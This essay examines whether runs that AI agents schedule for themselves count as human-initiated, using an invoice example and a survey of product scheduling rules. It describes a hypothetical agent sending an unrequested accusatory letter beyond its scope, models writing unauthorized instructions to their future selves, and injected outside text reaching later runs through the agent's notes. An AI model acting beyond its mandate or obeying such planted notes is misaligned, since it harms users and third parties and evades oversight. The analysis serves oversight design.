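# Whether runs an AI agent schedules for itself count as human-initiated

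## What is a self-scheduled run, and why does it matter who started it?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by sending email, editing files or querying a database. Most agents start work when someone types a message and stop when they have an answer. Some can now also schedule their own work: before stopping, the agent sets a time to start again and writes down what it should do then, often with nobody watching when it does. A *run* is one stretch of work, from the moment something wakes the agent until it stops. A *self-scheduled run* is one whose time, and often whose task, the agent chose during an earlier run. Amp's *Right on Schedule*, which announces such a feature in a coding agent, describes agents that "set their own schedules and wake themselves up".

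The user may have specified very little about a self-scheduled run. Someone who tells an agent to "follow up as needed" has agreed to some kind of follow-up, but hasn't said when it should happen or what the agent should do. If the agent then causes harm a week and a half later, in a run nobody specifically requested, it is unclear whether the user, the agent, or both started that run.

### From model to agent

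On its own, a language model runs only when a program sends it text, and it stops once it has returned text in reply. It has no clock, and it has no access to earlier exchanges unless the program sends that text again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a model a "stateless text-completion engine".

Everything else is the job of the *harness*, the ordinary software that feeds the model text, executes its tool requests and keeps its schedule. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user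 or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user, and in Bolin's account control then returns to the user.

A scheduling tool changes that last step. The event that starts a run is its *trigger*, which can be a typed message, a clock time, or an outside signal such as an alert from a monitoring system. Once the harness keeps a timer, the agent can start running again without the user doing anything.

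### The unpaid invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a $1,200 invoice paid and adds "follow up as needed". On day 0 the agent sends the client a reminder and schedules a check for day 3. On day 3 it sends a second reminder and schedules another run for day 10. The client pays on day 9. On day 10 the agent writes to the client's manager alleging non-payment, and the user loses the contract.

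The model sets up the day-10 run on day 3, when it calls a scheduling tool near the end of that day's work. In Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, which is typical, the call must include the instruction that the agent should receive later and the time to send it, which can be a delay, a fixed date or a repeating interval. The harness saves both and returns the time when the schedule will next fire. The saved instruction is the *stored prompt*. The model then writes its closing message and the run ends.

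No model runs for the next seven days. The scheduled run exists only as an entry in a list. Docker's schedules disappear when the session restarts, so they would be a poor choice for a week-long gap. Other harnesses write the entry to permanent storage. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, for instance, describes a database table and an alarm that wakes the agent when an entry is due. When the client's money arrives on day 9, the stored prompt does not change.

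When the timer fires on day 10, the harness may first check a general setting that can block the run. *Agent reminders*, a documentation page for the agent platform Trinity, describes self-set reminders that fire only while the agent's "autonomy mode" is on, and this mode is off by default in a new agent. If nothing blocks the run, the harness calls the model with the stored prompt, with no human present. Docker's scheduler only delivers the instruction, and the agent works out what to do with its usual tools. In the example, the model requests the email tool, the harness sends the letter, and the run ends. The agent may schedule another run before then, and Cloudflare gives sample code in which each run schedules the next until something cancels the chain.

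The prompt the agent stored on day 3 determines when it decided to send the letter, though the client's manager receives the same letter either way. If the prompt was "write to the client's manager about the unpaid invoice", the agent decided on the letter while the invoice was still unpaid, and its mistake on day 10 was not checking whether that had changed. If the prompt was only "continue with the invoice", the agent chose both to write to the manager and to make the accusation on day 10, a day after the payment arrived.

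The *developer*, meaning whoever builds the model or the agent product, can choose whether an agent schedules its own runs. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system for running coding agents that supports two arrangements. An agent can register its own timer, or it can sit idle until a separate supervisor program decides when to wake it and what work to give it. Hive's production deployment uses the supervisor for every agent, because agents that ran their own loops would silently stop or lose context. The choice was made for reliability, not consent, but it still moves the decision about timing from the model to software whose rules a person wrote.

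### Four cases

How much of a later run the human decided in advance varies considerably. Four cases cover most of the possibilities, ordered here from the most decided in advance to the least.

| Case | What the user fixes | What the agent fixes | The invoice version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | The task and the moment | The manner of doing it | "Send the client a reminder now" |
| User's schedule | The task and the time | The manner of doing it | "Send a reminder on day 3" |
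| Agent's timing | A goal | The times | "Keep reminding the client until they pay" |
| Agent's timing and task | A general purpose at most | The times and the acts | "Follow up as needed", after which the agent plans a letter to the manager |

The scheduling request alone is a poor guide to whether a run is self-scheduled. In one of Amp's sample instructions, a user asks the agent to merge some code and send a reminder in two days to clean up after it. The agent makes the request to the scheduling tool, but the user specified the time and the task. Under the definition above, the run is not self-scheduled, even though its entry in the harness's list may have the same form as an entry for a run the agent thought up alone.

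Agents that choose their own timing are already in ordinary use. In Anthropic's coding agent, a user can ask for a repeated check without setting an interval. After each round, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour based on what it has just observed, and prints its reason. It can also end the series when it judges the task complete. The runtime in *Springdrift* (2026) goes further and lets the agent schedule its own work sessions and recurring research. By default, it limits the agent to 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text in which model usage is measured) per hour. These limits restrict only how much the agent does, so it could still send a letter to the wrong person while staying well within them.

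The invoice example moves down the table over time. The day-3 reminder repeats what the agent did on day 0, at a time the agent chose, and few users would be surprised by it. By day 10, with no further input from the user, the agent has also chosen a new recipient and a new kind of message.

Some runs do not fit neatly into the table, because the time can be fixed while the task stays open. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a "heartbeat" in the agent software OpenClaw. By default, the harness wakes the agent every 30 minutes with a stored prompt to read a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. The developer's default sets the time, but the agent judges each time whether there is anything to do.

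Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found this split in a dozen open-source projects, most of them complete agents and a few of them components. Code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer going off while the user is away, and the model decides what to do with it. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified companion agents. One of them had mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a certain school, and after a scheduled wake-up her agent searched the school's website without being asked. She said that "waking him up was programmed", but that what he did next was his own decision. Nine of the ten interviewees described their agents as romantic partners, so it is not surprising that they readily saw a will at work, and an interview cannot settle what caused the search. But her distinction between the wake-up and the choice of what to do with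 it matches the one the researchers had found in the code.

### What hangs on the answer

Who started a run matters partly because it may affect what permissions the run should have. Cloudflare's scheduled tasks can do anything a user's message can, including sending email. That seems reasonable if the user started the day-10 run, since the same person would be using the same permissions on a later date. If the agent started it, there is a case for giving the run fewer permissions. Anthropic sets one such limit on its cloud-based scheduled tasks. The agent treats the stored prompt as its assignment, but the prompt does not count as the user's approval of anything during the run.

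*Attribution* means treating an act as a given person's act, for example in a log or a contract. Whatever Anthropic's scheduled tasks do through a user's linked accounts "appears as you", and the client's manager in the example would likewise see a letter from the user. Software logs vary in whom they name. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the code-hosting service records timed jobs under a named user, and someone who only changes a project's default branch can become the recorded actor for jobs that another person set up. *Use action user as the trigger user of schedules*, a code change in the competing system Forgejo, takes the opposite approach, on the grounds that a timed job should belong to a system account, "not a real user". The name in a log may therefore reflect a software convention and be little help in identifying who started the job.

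The same facts can determine who owes money. Under the US rules on consumers' electronic payments, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Initiation and authority are separate parts of that test. These rules would not cover a lost contract, because it is not a bank transfer, but the dispute over the invoice would be similar. The user would deny having permitted the letter, and the developer would point out that the user set the agent to work.

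The answer also affects whether we can say that a system acts only when a person asks it to, a claim that some arguments for the safety of AI rely on. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) describes scheduled runs as making Codex "proactive", in contrast to waiting for the user to come back and ask. Its examples are mild: a review every Friday and a morning brief. If a Friday review that the user requested already counts as proactive, the letter to the manager is much harder to describe as something the system did only when asked. A defender of that description can reply that the user did ask, once, on day 0.

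### Starting, permitting, answering

That reply conflates initiation, permission and responsibility, which we ordinarily distinguish. Initiation is starting an act, permission is agreeing to it, and responsibility is answering for it afterwards. A host who lets a guest light fireworks has permitted something that the guest starts. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that the owner neither started nor permitted. Likewise, the user could be responsible for the day-10 letter even if the agent started the run, so establishing the user's responsibility doesn't establish who started it.

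Each question also depends on different facts about the invoice. Who started the run depends on how one ranks the timer, the agent's scheduling request on day 3 and the user's original message. Who permitted it depends on what "follow up as needed" covers. That phrase is a *general consent*, a permission that states a purpose rather than particular acts, and it covers a reminder much more clearly than an accusation sent over the client's head. Who answers for the letter depends on such things as whether the developer could have made the agent check for payment first, and whether the user could have seen the schedule and cancelled it.

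*PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, made part of this separation well before agents could schedule themselves. It provides a vocabulary for recording where data came from and how it was produced. An activity has a trigger, which sets it off, and may also have a "starter", the earlier activity that produced the trigger. Responsibility is recorded in separate entries, including one for delegation, where a delegate acts for someone else who "retains some responsibility" for the outcome.

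In those terms, the day-10 run has the stored schedule entry as its trigger and the day-3 run as its starter, while the agent acts as a delegate of the user. The entry for responsibility includes a human, but the entry for the start does not. Tracing the starters back from day 10 to day 3 and then to day 0 leads to a message that a person typed. W3C's vocabulary can record this whole chain, but it has no rule for whether that message makes the day-10 run the user's own. W3C also says that everyone in a line of delegation is responsible in some way, but it doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears.

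## How do today's agent products treat the authority of a later run?

W3C's vocabulary doesn't settle whether a message typed on day 0 makes the day-10 run the user's own. Companies that sell scheduling agents have to settle it in practice, because their software either sends the letter or holds it back. Their documentation covers what the agent is permitted to do with nobody watching and what counts as the user's agreement, but it has little about who starts a run.

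### Claude Code on the user's own machine

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command called `/loop` that repeats a prompt while a session stays open. If the user sets no interval, the model picks each delay and gives its reason, as in the self-paced checks mentioned earlier. If a round ends and the model has neither set the next wake-up nor ended the loop, the harness schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, which leads to a run that neither the model nor the user requested. The loop expires after seven days, so one begun on day 0 of the invoice case would end before day 10.

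The user can also leave out the prompt. A bare `/loop` runs a maintenance prompt that Anthropic wrote. The agent first continues unfinished work from the conversation, then attends to the current pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review). If nothing else is pending, it does cleanup such as hunting for bugs. The user has typed only the command, the developer has supplied the list of duties, and the model chooses when to run and which specific actions to take.

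Anthropic restricts what the agent may do under this prompt. It should start no new initiatives outside those duties, and irreversible actions such as deleting files "only proceed when they continue something the transcript already authorized". Permission for a later act therefore has to come from something already in the conversation. A second reminder to the client would clearly be allowed. The letter to the manager is harder to classify, because it could be seen as continuing the effort to get paid or as a new act against a new person, and the model has to decide which. The restriction comes with Anthropic's built-in prompt, so users who replace that prompt with their own file have to write in any limit themselves.

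The Claude desktop app also offers local tasks, which start a fresh session at set times. They are stricter than `/loop` about self-scheduling, because Anthropic lets a task change its own schedule or prompt only if the user clicks "Run now" and approves the change each time. An unattended agent therefore can't rewrite its next assignment this way. Under such a rule, the agent in the invoice case would have needed the user at the keyboard on day 3, when it planned the letter.

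A user's approval of a tool can carry over to later runs, though. Anthropic advises users to run a new task once by hand, watch for permission requests and select "always allow" for each. Later runs then skip most of those requests, and the user can inspect and revoke the saved approvals. The user is present and does consent, but the consent covers the tool rather than a particular use of it. Someone who chose "always allow" for the email tool when it sent a polite reminder would also have allowed the accusation, unless the approval was limited by recipient.

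### An assignment that is not an approval

Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's laptop is closed. Their stored prompts assign work but don't approve anything. Anthropic explains that a task firing shows only that "an authorized session" on the account stored the prompt earlier, so the prompt does not count as live input from the user.

"An authorized session" is a weaker guarantee than "the user". A person can create a cloud task by describing it in conversation, and Claude then asks some questions and saves the result, so Claude may well have chosen the wording. Anthropic's rule works no matter who wrote the text, since it gives the text no power to approve anything.

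Text from outside gets even less trust. A monitoring system can start a cloud task over the internet and attach an error report. The harness labels that report as untrusted data, and Claude should ignore any instructions in it unless the stored prompt says to act on them. Anthropic's reason is that anyone with the task's access token can send text. But the harness also labels text this way when a signed-in user enters it with the "Run now" button on the website, so the user's new text has less authority than the older stored prompt.

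If the stored prompt can't approve an action, the decision normally falls to a second model, a classifier. Users do not choose a permission mode for cloud tasks, and new sessions normally start in "auto mode", in which the classifier allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The run still stops for a person in some cases, such as when an action matches a rule that requires asking or when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. For most other actions the classifier's decision is final, but *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) quotes Anthropic figures according to which automated review of this kind misses 17% of genuine overreach.

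Anything the task does through linked accounts also appears as the user's own action. Code changes carry the user's GitHub name, and Slack messages come from the user's Slack account. By default, a new task can read from and write to all connected accounts until the user removes them.

The two rules are compatible as security rules. One covers what the agent may infer about the user's wishes, and the other covers which account the agent uses. Similarly, an assistant can have a key to the office without having permission to sign contracts there. Anthropic's reluctance to treat an old prompt as fresh consent is also sound, because the user who saved the prompt couldn't have known what the agent would find when it ran.

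Anthropic does not treat the prompt as the user's approval, but this matters only where a step requires approval. If the classifier lets the email through, it goes out in the user's name even though no person has agreed to it since day 0. The client's manager sees an email from the user and cannot tell that nothing in the product counted as the user's approval of it.

In one narrow case in the same documentation, what started the run changes what the agent may do. Claude can publish web pages, called artifacts. In the "Accept edits" permission mode, a run started by the clock or by "Run now" can usually publish a new page, visible only to the user, without asking. If an outside program or a GitHub event started the run, Claude asks first. Here Anthropic treats a scheduled start like a human click. That is reasonable for a schedule the user set. It would be much less reasonable for a wake-up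 the agent chose, and the rule has no separate category for one.

### Codex: no questions, or no wider scope

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (April 2026) describes Codex as able to "take on ongoing and repeatable work". According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex's scheduled runs, called automations, have their approval policy set to "never" wherever the organization's policy allows, so Codex doesn't stop to ask for approval. If an administrator has forbidden that setting, the automation uses the approval behavior of the user's selected mode.

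The sandbox restrains such a run by setting technical limits on what its commands can reach. In read-only mode, a tool call fails if it needs to change files or use the network. In the middle setting, Codex can edit files inside the project folder, but calls that need the network or other applications still fail unless the user has put particular commands on an allowed list. With full access, Codex can change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI describes as "elevated risk". These limits are easy to state and enforce, but they don't take an action's purpose into account, so a sandbox that allows email will allow it whether the message is a reminder or an accusation.

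Codex can draft an automation's prompt for the user, choose the type of automation and update it "when the scope or cadence changes". OpenAI recommends testing the prompt by hand first and reviewing the first few results. For a prompt attached to an ongoing conversation, it also recommends specifying when the agent should stop or ask for input, so the stopping rule may be in text that the agent wrote and can revise.

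OpenAI's consumer product works differently. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, actions that require approval "may pause the task". Tasks can also start when an email or a Slack message arrives, and users can share them with others, who schedule them for themselves. One person may therefore write the prompt, another turn on the task, and a third send the email that triggers it.

The most ambitious design is a "Persistent mode" for Codex that OpenAI has not launched. In late August 2026, *Wired* reported that the mode was in Codex's public code, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) quotes the report at length. When a user selects the mode, the agent will "continue working until put to sleep". It is instructed to treat its work as unfinished after answering a request and to create follow-up tasks for itself, drawing on past conversations and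 "knowledge of the user". It can also message the user unprompted, but only sparingly.

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the prompt template in that code. Before each sleep, the agent records its goal, the recent status, the criteria for completion and the time of its next check. It checks active work every one to three minutes, and less often when progress slows. If the user asked for continued monitoring, the agent may not end the task on its own. This is the last of the four cases set out earlier, in which the agent decides both when to run and what to do.

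OpenAI limits this freedom in one sentence: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." An agent must get approval before altering anything outside the user's own system. The article gives an invented example, based on the template, in which an agent fixes a faulty test, keeps checking until the fix has passed, and notices two similar faults in the same file. The agent then asks whether to repair them, because its task included watching its own fix but not repairing the neighboring code.

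That is a sensible reading of the sentence, but a request to fix one test has a clear scope. With "follow up as needed", the agent has to work out the scope before it can avoid broadening it. The approval requirement for outside changes helps the invoice user more, because the manager's inbox is plainly outside the user's system and the agent would have to ask however it interpreted the phrase. The harness would partly enforce this, since *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) reports that the existing sandbox and approval settings stay in force.

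In that article, an OpenAI spokesperson also said the company was testing the feature and had "no immediate plans to launch it". On September 3, 2026, *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* found the mode still disabled on OpenAI's servers. Because the mode was unreleased, its rules show what OpenAI intended rather than how a product behaves with real users.

Cloudflare's toolkit for developers takes a simpler approach than any of these. By default, a run the agent schedules for itself can do anything that a run started by a user's message can, though developers can add their own checks. The table shows what each design would mean for the letter.

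| Product | Rule when nobody is present | The day-10 letter |
|---|---|---|
| `/loop` with the built-in prompt | Irreversible acts must continue something already authorized | Depends on how the model reads "continue"; the loop would have expired by then |
| Claude cloud tasks | The stored prompt assigns work but approves nothing | Goes out in the user's name unless the classifier blocks it or a rule says to ask |
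| Codex automations | No approval requests, where policy allows | Fails if the sandbox blocks it; otherwise goes out |
| Codex Persistent mode (unreleased) | Scope stays the same; outside changes need approval | The agent should stop and ask |
| Cloudflare scheduled tasks | Same powers as a user's message | Goes out unless the developer has added a check |

### How an agent's note becomes an instruction

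All of these rules assume that the agent can tell whose words it is reading. Self-scheduling makes that difficult, for a fairly mundane reason.

A chat model receives text in separate labeled slots for the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and results from tools. Developers train models to give these slots different weight, and a model normally treats a request in the user's slot as an instruction to carry out.

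On day 3 of the invoice case, the model writes "write to the client's manager about the unpaid invoice" as part of its call to the scheduling tool. At this point the sentence is model output and has no authority as an instruction. The harness copies it into the schedule along with a time but doesn't record who wrote it, unless the developer has added a field for that. On day 10 the harness has to give the model something to respond to, so it puts the sentence where a user's message would go. The model reads it as a request and carries it out. The agent's own plan has gained a user's authority without any component malfunctioning.

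Developers can keep the user's words separate from the text that restarts the agent. In Codex's goal mode, a user states an objective and the agent works on it turn after turn. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how the harness preserves the user's wording by storing the objective as a structured record outside the chat, and starts each further turn by inserting a template from the developer. Persistent mode's checkpoint protects the user's wording less, because the agent writes the goal in its own terms before going to sleep, and "get the invoice paid" may become "escalate until the invoice is paid".

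A stranger's words can reach a later run by the same route. Suppose the client's accounts office had replied on day 3 that disputes go to the manager, and the agent had copied this into its note. The reply would have been labeled untrusted if it had reached a Claude cloud task as attached text, but it has no such label inside the agent's own note. Codex has blocked one source of such text since version 0.150.0, which stopped projects that the user hasn't marked as trusted from supplying standing instructions to the agent. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* points out that a hostile project could otherwise add follow-up tasks to a persistent agent's queue. Bad instructions can also come from the model itself. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorized instructions into summaries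 that they later worked from.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should weigh text from different sources. In editions before the revision of October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The model's earlier output, tool results and quoted text had no authority by default. Under that ranking, the agent's note has no authority on day 3, but it has a user's authority on day 10 if the harness delivers it as a user message. The ranking therefore depends on the harness labeling the source of each message correctly. Under the 2025 text, agents were also supposed to keep within an agreed scope that included a condition for stopping unless the user renewed it. "Follow up as needed" contains no such condition, so an agent following this guidance would have had to ask for one on day 0.

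The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to addressing self-scheduled runs. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not orders. But when one instance of Claude directs others, it has the role of an operator (a business that deploys the model) or a user, so it can give them work. The rule for approvals is stricter. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other evidence. When Claude writes instructions or memories for itself, it should also make the relevant approvals easy to verify.

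The day-3 run directs the day-10 run much as one agent instance directs another. If so, the agent's note properly assigns work to the later run but does not count as approval, the same distinction Anthropic makes for cloud tasks. If the note reads "the user is happy to escalate", the later run should look for the message in which the user said so. In the invoice case, it would find only "follow up as needed".

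### Whose name the run carries

Labels inside the prompt help the agent, but outside parties, such as the email service, see only the identity under which a request arrives. Businesses increasingly give agents their own identities, and OpenAI lists agent identity among the controls on the persistent agents it runs internally.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which puts agents into a company's directory alongside its staff, distinguishes an agent acting on behalf of a signed-in user from one acting autonomously. An agent acting for a user works with permissions that the user has delegated, while an autonomous agent works with permissions granted to the agent itself, and its requests need not include a user.

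Either way, the agent presents a token, a signed piece of data that the receiving service checks. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a token can express delegation. The token names the user as its subject and adds an "act" claim naming whoever is acting for that user. Without the second name, the service can't tell the agent from the person, which the standard calls impersonation. If one agent hands work to another, the claims can be nested to record the chain. Of the actors listed, the service considers only the current one when deciding whether to grant access, and the earlier ones are included for information.

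For the day-10 letter, a token of this kind would name the user, and the agent as the actor, which is better than a letter that appears to come from the user. But a token for a reminder the user requested a minute ago could have the same contents, because the "act" claim identifies who is acting and for whom but has no field for who chose the moment or when the user last said anything.

Delegated access also tends to begin with a person signing in, but nobody signs in on day 10. The developer can keep a renewable credential from day 0, which puts the user's name on a run that the agent scheduled. Or the agent can use its own identity, but then the record omits the user, who is still owed the money. Neither record shows that the user set the purpose of the run and the agent chose its time and task.

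Engineers have proposed extensions through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards. A 2025 draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka would have the user consent to a specific agent at sign-in, and the resulting token would name both of them. This covers the first permission but doesn't change how later runs are treated. The first version of another 2025 draft, *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, addressed the question more directly. It had one field for the agent performing an action and another for the human or system that initiated it, and an autonomous agent could leave the second field empty. For a run on day 10, a developer would have to decide whether to enter the user, enter the scheduler or leave that field empty.

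### A log entry for the day-10 run

A log can avoid forcing that choice by recording the separate facts and letting readers judge. Existing run histories record some of these facts. Anthropic's desktop app lists every past run of a local task, including skipped runs and why they were skipped. Its cloud history marks finished runs as succeeded, failed or cancelled. "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the run that lost the user a contract would very likely be marked that way.

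An entry for the invoice case could look like this:

```text
Run:                     invoice follow-up, third run
Due:                     day 10, 09:00
Started:                 day 10, 09:04
Trigger:                 clock
Time set by:             agent, during the day-3 run
Prompt written by:       agent, during the day-3 run
Stored prompt:           "Write to the client's manager
                         about the unpaid invoice"
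Outside text in prompt:  none
User statement relied on: "Follow up as needed" (day 0)
Last live user input:    day 0
Acting for / acting:     the user / the agent
Action:                  email to the client's manager
Approved by:             no person; automatic check passed
Payment last checked:    day 3
```

The due time and the start time need separate lines because they can be far apart. Anthropic warns that a local task set for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. By then, a message that was accurate in the morning may no longer be. The time and the prompt also need separate lines. If the user asked for a check on day 10 and the agent wrote only the prompt, the line for the time would name the user and the line for the prompt would name the agent.

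The harness can fill in nearly all of this from its own records. It handled the scheduling call, so it has a record that the agent made the call during the day-3 run, and it has the time of the last typed message. The harness can't as easily establish whether the prompt contains outside text, because an agent can paraphrase what it has read.

For the line with the user's statement, the agent will in practice judge which of the user's words the letter relies on, and it has an incentive to find some. The harness should therefore copy the user's original message in full, with its date, rather than accept the agent's summary. A reader of the entry above can then see four words from day 0 next to an email to a person the user never mentioned.

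## What would have to be true for a run to count as human-initiated?

The log entry for the day-10 run shows who set the time, who wrote the prompt and when the user last typed anything. Two readers can accept every line of it and still disagree about whether the user started the run, because they may have different ideas of what starting a run takes. At least five criteria are plausible:

1. *Ancestry*: the run would not have happened without some human act.
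2. *Immediate trigger*: a human act started this run.
3. *Determination*: the human's words fixed whether the run would happen, when it would happen and what the agent would do.
4. *Authorization*: the run falls within what the human permitted.
5. *Awareness*: a human knew the run was coming and could have stopped it.

A typed request normally meets all five criteria, so the question hardly matters for agents that run only on request. Someone who types "Send the client a reminder now" starts the run, leaves the agent little to decide, permits the run and knows about it. A run started by a clock meets some criteria but not others. The table applies the criteria to the four cases set out earlier, using the same invoice.

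| Criterion | Typed request | User's schedule | Agent's timing | Agent's timing and task | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Met | Met | Met | Met | Every run of every agent passes |
| Immediate trigger | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Rules out an alarm the user set personally |
| Determination | Met, apart from the wording | Met, apart from the wording | Task fixed, times open | Not met | Comes in degrees, with no obvious cut-off |
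| Authorization | Met | Met | Met for reminders | Met for a reminder, doubtful for the letter | People permit things they don't start, and start things nobody permitted |
| Awareness | Met | Met until the user forgets | Met only if the user learns of the schedule | Met only if the user learns of the schedule | A person can know of a run and be able to stop it without having started it |

### Ancestry

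The day-10 run passes the ancestry test because the agent would not have looked at the invoice without the user's message on day 0. But the run also depended on the engineers who built the harness and on the client who ordered the work, and we wouldn't say the client initiated a letter complaining about them. Every run depends on some human act, since people build computers and switch them on, so the test can't distinguish human-initiated runs from others.

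A narrower test could require the human act to cause the run in the right way. Similarly, the causal theory of human action, which Donald Davidson made popular, defines an action as an event with a suitable mental cause, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Pacherie (2000) retells Davidson's own counterexample in *The Content of Intentions*. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally.

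John Searle answered by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A *prior intention* represents the action before it begins. An *intention in action* directly causes the movement and guides it until it is complete. The climber never had an intention in action. Similarly, the invoice user's wish to be paid led to the letter, but the user did not guide any of the steps in between.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the view that the user started the run, though. The agent chose the letter as a means of getting the invoice paid, which the user wanted, while the climber's nerves had no aim. So the user's wish led to the letter less accidentally than the climber's wish led to the fall. But it still did so through choices the user didn't make, and judging the run by its ancestry leaves those choices out.

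### The immediate trigger and the user's own alarm

The immediate trigger is the easiest criterion to check, because the harness can record whether a message or a clock started the run, but it is too strict. If a user says "send a reminder on day 3" and is asleep when the agent sends it, no human act directly triggers the run. Yet it would be odd to say that someone other than the user started it, as it would be with an alarm clock the user set the night before.

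Searle's distinction doesn't help much here, because the sleeping user had a prior intention on day 0 and has no intention in action on day 3. Searle also observed that an intention in action is normally "much more determinate" than the prior intention. In this case, the user intended to send a reminder, but the agent chooses the particular words.

Alfred Mele makes a related distinction between distal intentions, which concern the future, and proximal intentions, which concern the present. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*, argues that we don't need two kinds. Someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes will then intend to raise it now, and this is the same intention at a later time. If so, perhaps the user's intention from day 0 lasts until day 3 and starts the run.

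Brozzo's argument assumes that the person keeps track of the time, though, and here the harness does that. A scheduled run can also go ahead after the user has dropped the intention behind it, whereas an ordinary action would stop. Brozzo borrows Brian O'Shaughnessy's example of someone swimming the English Channel, who will stop if they no longer intend to cross. If the user changes their mind on day 2 but forgets to cancel the schedule, the stored entry still starts the run and the reminder goes out.

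A simpler account is that the user's act was setting the alarm. The user finished that act on day 0, and the reminder is its intended result. We already treat some results as part of what a person does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), someone paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. That person poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even without wanting to harm them. If a foreseen result can count as something the person did, an intended result should too, and a three-day delay doesn't seem to change that.

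This account works only if the user had a fairly good idea on day 0 of what the clock would set off. The user who scheduled a reminder did, but the user who said "follow up as needed" had no idea that the agent would send a letter to the manager. So the account covers the reminder because the user determined what would happen, and it doesn't extend to the letter.

### Counting the choices left open

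*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* sorts background agents by two questions: "Who holds the alarm? Who holds the task list?" The first is about who determines when a run happens, and the second is about who determines what it does. The criterion also includes who determines whether the run happens at all, since an agent told to follow up "as needed" may decide not to.

Instructions differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. "Every Monday at 9, send this text", with a named recipient, leaves it no choice. Suppose instead that an agent told to "follow up as needed" will send one message, and can choose any of 14 days, 4 recipients and 3 kinds of message, such as a reminder, a question or an accusation. It then has 14 × 4 × 3 = 168 options, or about 7.4 bits of choice. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, and one bit is one yes-or-no choice between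 equal halves.

| Instruction | What the agent chooses | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every Monday at 9, send this text" | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| "Keep reminding the client until they pay" | The day of the next reminder | 14 | 3.8 |
| "Follow up as needed" | Day, recipient and kind of message | 168 | 7.4 |

So the user who says "follow up as needed" leaves the agent a little more than seven yes-or-no decisions for a single message.

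This count's main flaw is that it ignores how much more some choices matter than others. The day accounts for 3.8 of the 7.4 bits, more than the recipient and the kind of message put together. But a polite reminder to the accounts office would have been a nuisance at worst on any of the 14 days, while an accusation sent to the manager could have lost the contract on most of them. Timing still matters, since the accusation would at least have been true on day 8. Models also often misjudge when to act. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites a benchmark built from more than 28,000 real events, on which the best model correctly judged whether to step in at that moment only 64.4% of the time.

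The count also treats all 168 options as equally likely. If the agent picks the same mild reminder 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 167 options, the uncertainty falls from 7.4 bits to about 1.2 bits. A user who knows the agent well could then predict most of its follow-ups, which makes it more natural to say that the user started them. The user still wouldn't have predicted the letter to the manager.

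There is also no single correct way to divide up the options. If we count hours instead of days, the same four words leave 4,032 options, or about 12 bits, although the user has given the agent no extra freedom. We can therefore use the count to compare instructions on the same scale, but not to set a threshold below which a run is human-initiated.

### Plans that someone else fills in

Someone who counts self-scheduled runs as human-initiated could object that people constantly start things before settling the details. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain that this is sensible because people and robots have limited time to think and can't foresee everything, so detailed plans for the far future are often a waste of effort. It is better to decide on a goal first and work out the means later. In one of their examples, someone decides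 to pick up a book at a bookstore but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. Leaving these choices open doesn't make the purchase any less that person's own.

This seems right, so open choices alone don't show that the agent started the run. But the shopper who made the plan also fills in its details, which makes two kinds of check possible. First, the shopper normally rules out options that conflict with their other plans. If they intend to spend all their cash at lunch, for example, they won't plan to pay for the book in cash. Second, they can reconsider the plan when something unexpected happens.

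When a user says "follow up as needed", the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means without knowing most of the user's other plans. The user presumably intended to keep the client, but the agent did not have that intention, nor did it know about the payment on day 9. If the user had been planning the follow-ups, they would have ruled out sending an accusation to the client's superior, and they would have stopped once they heard about the payment.

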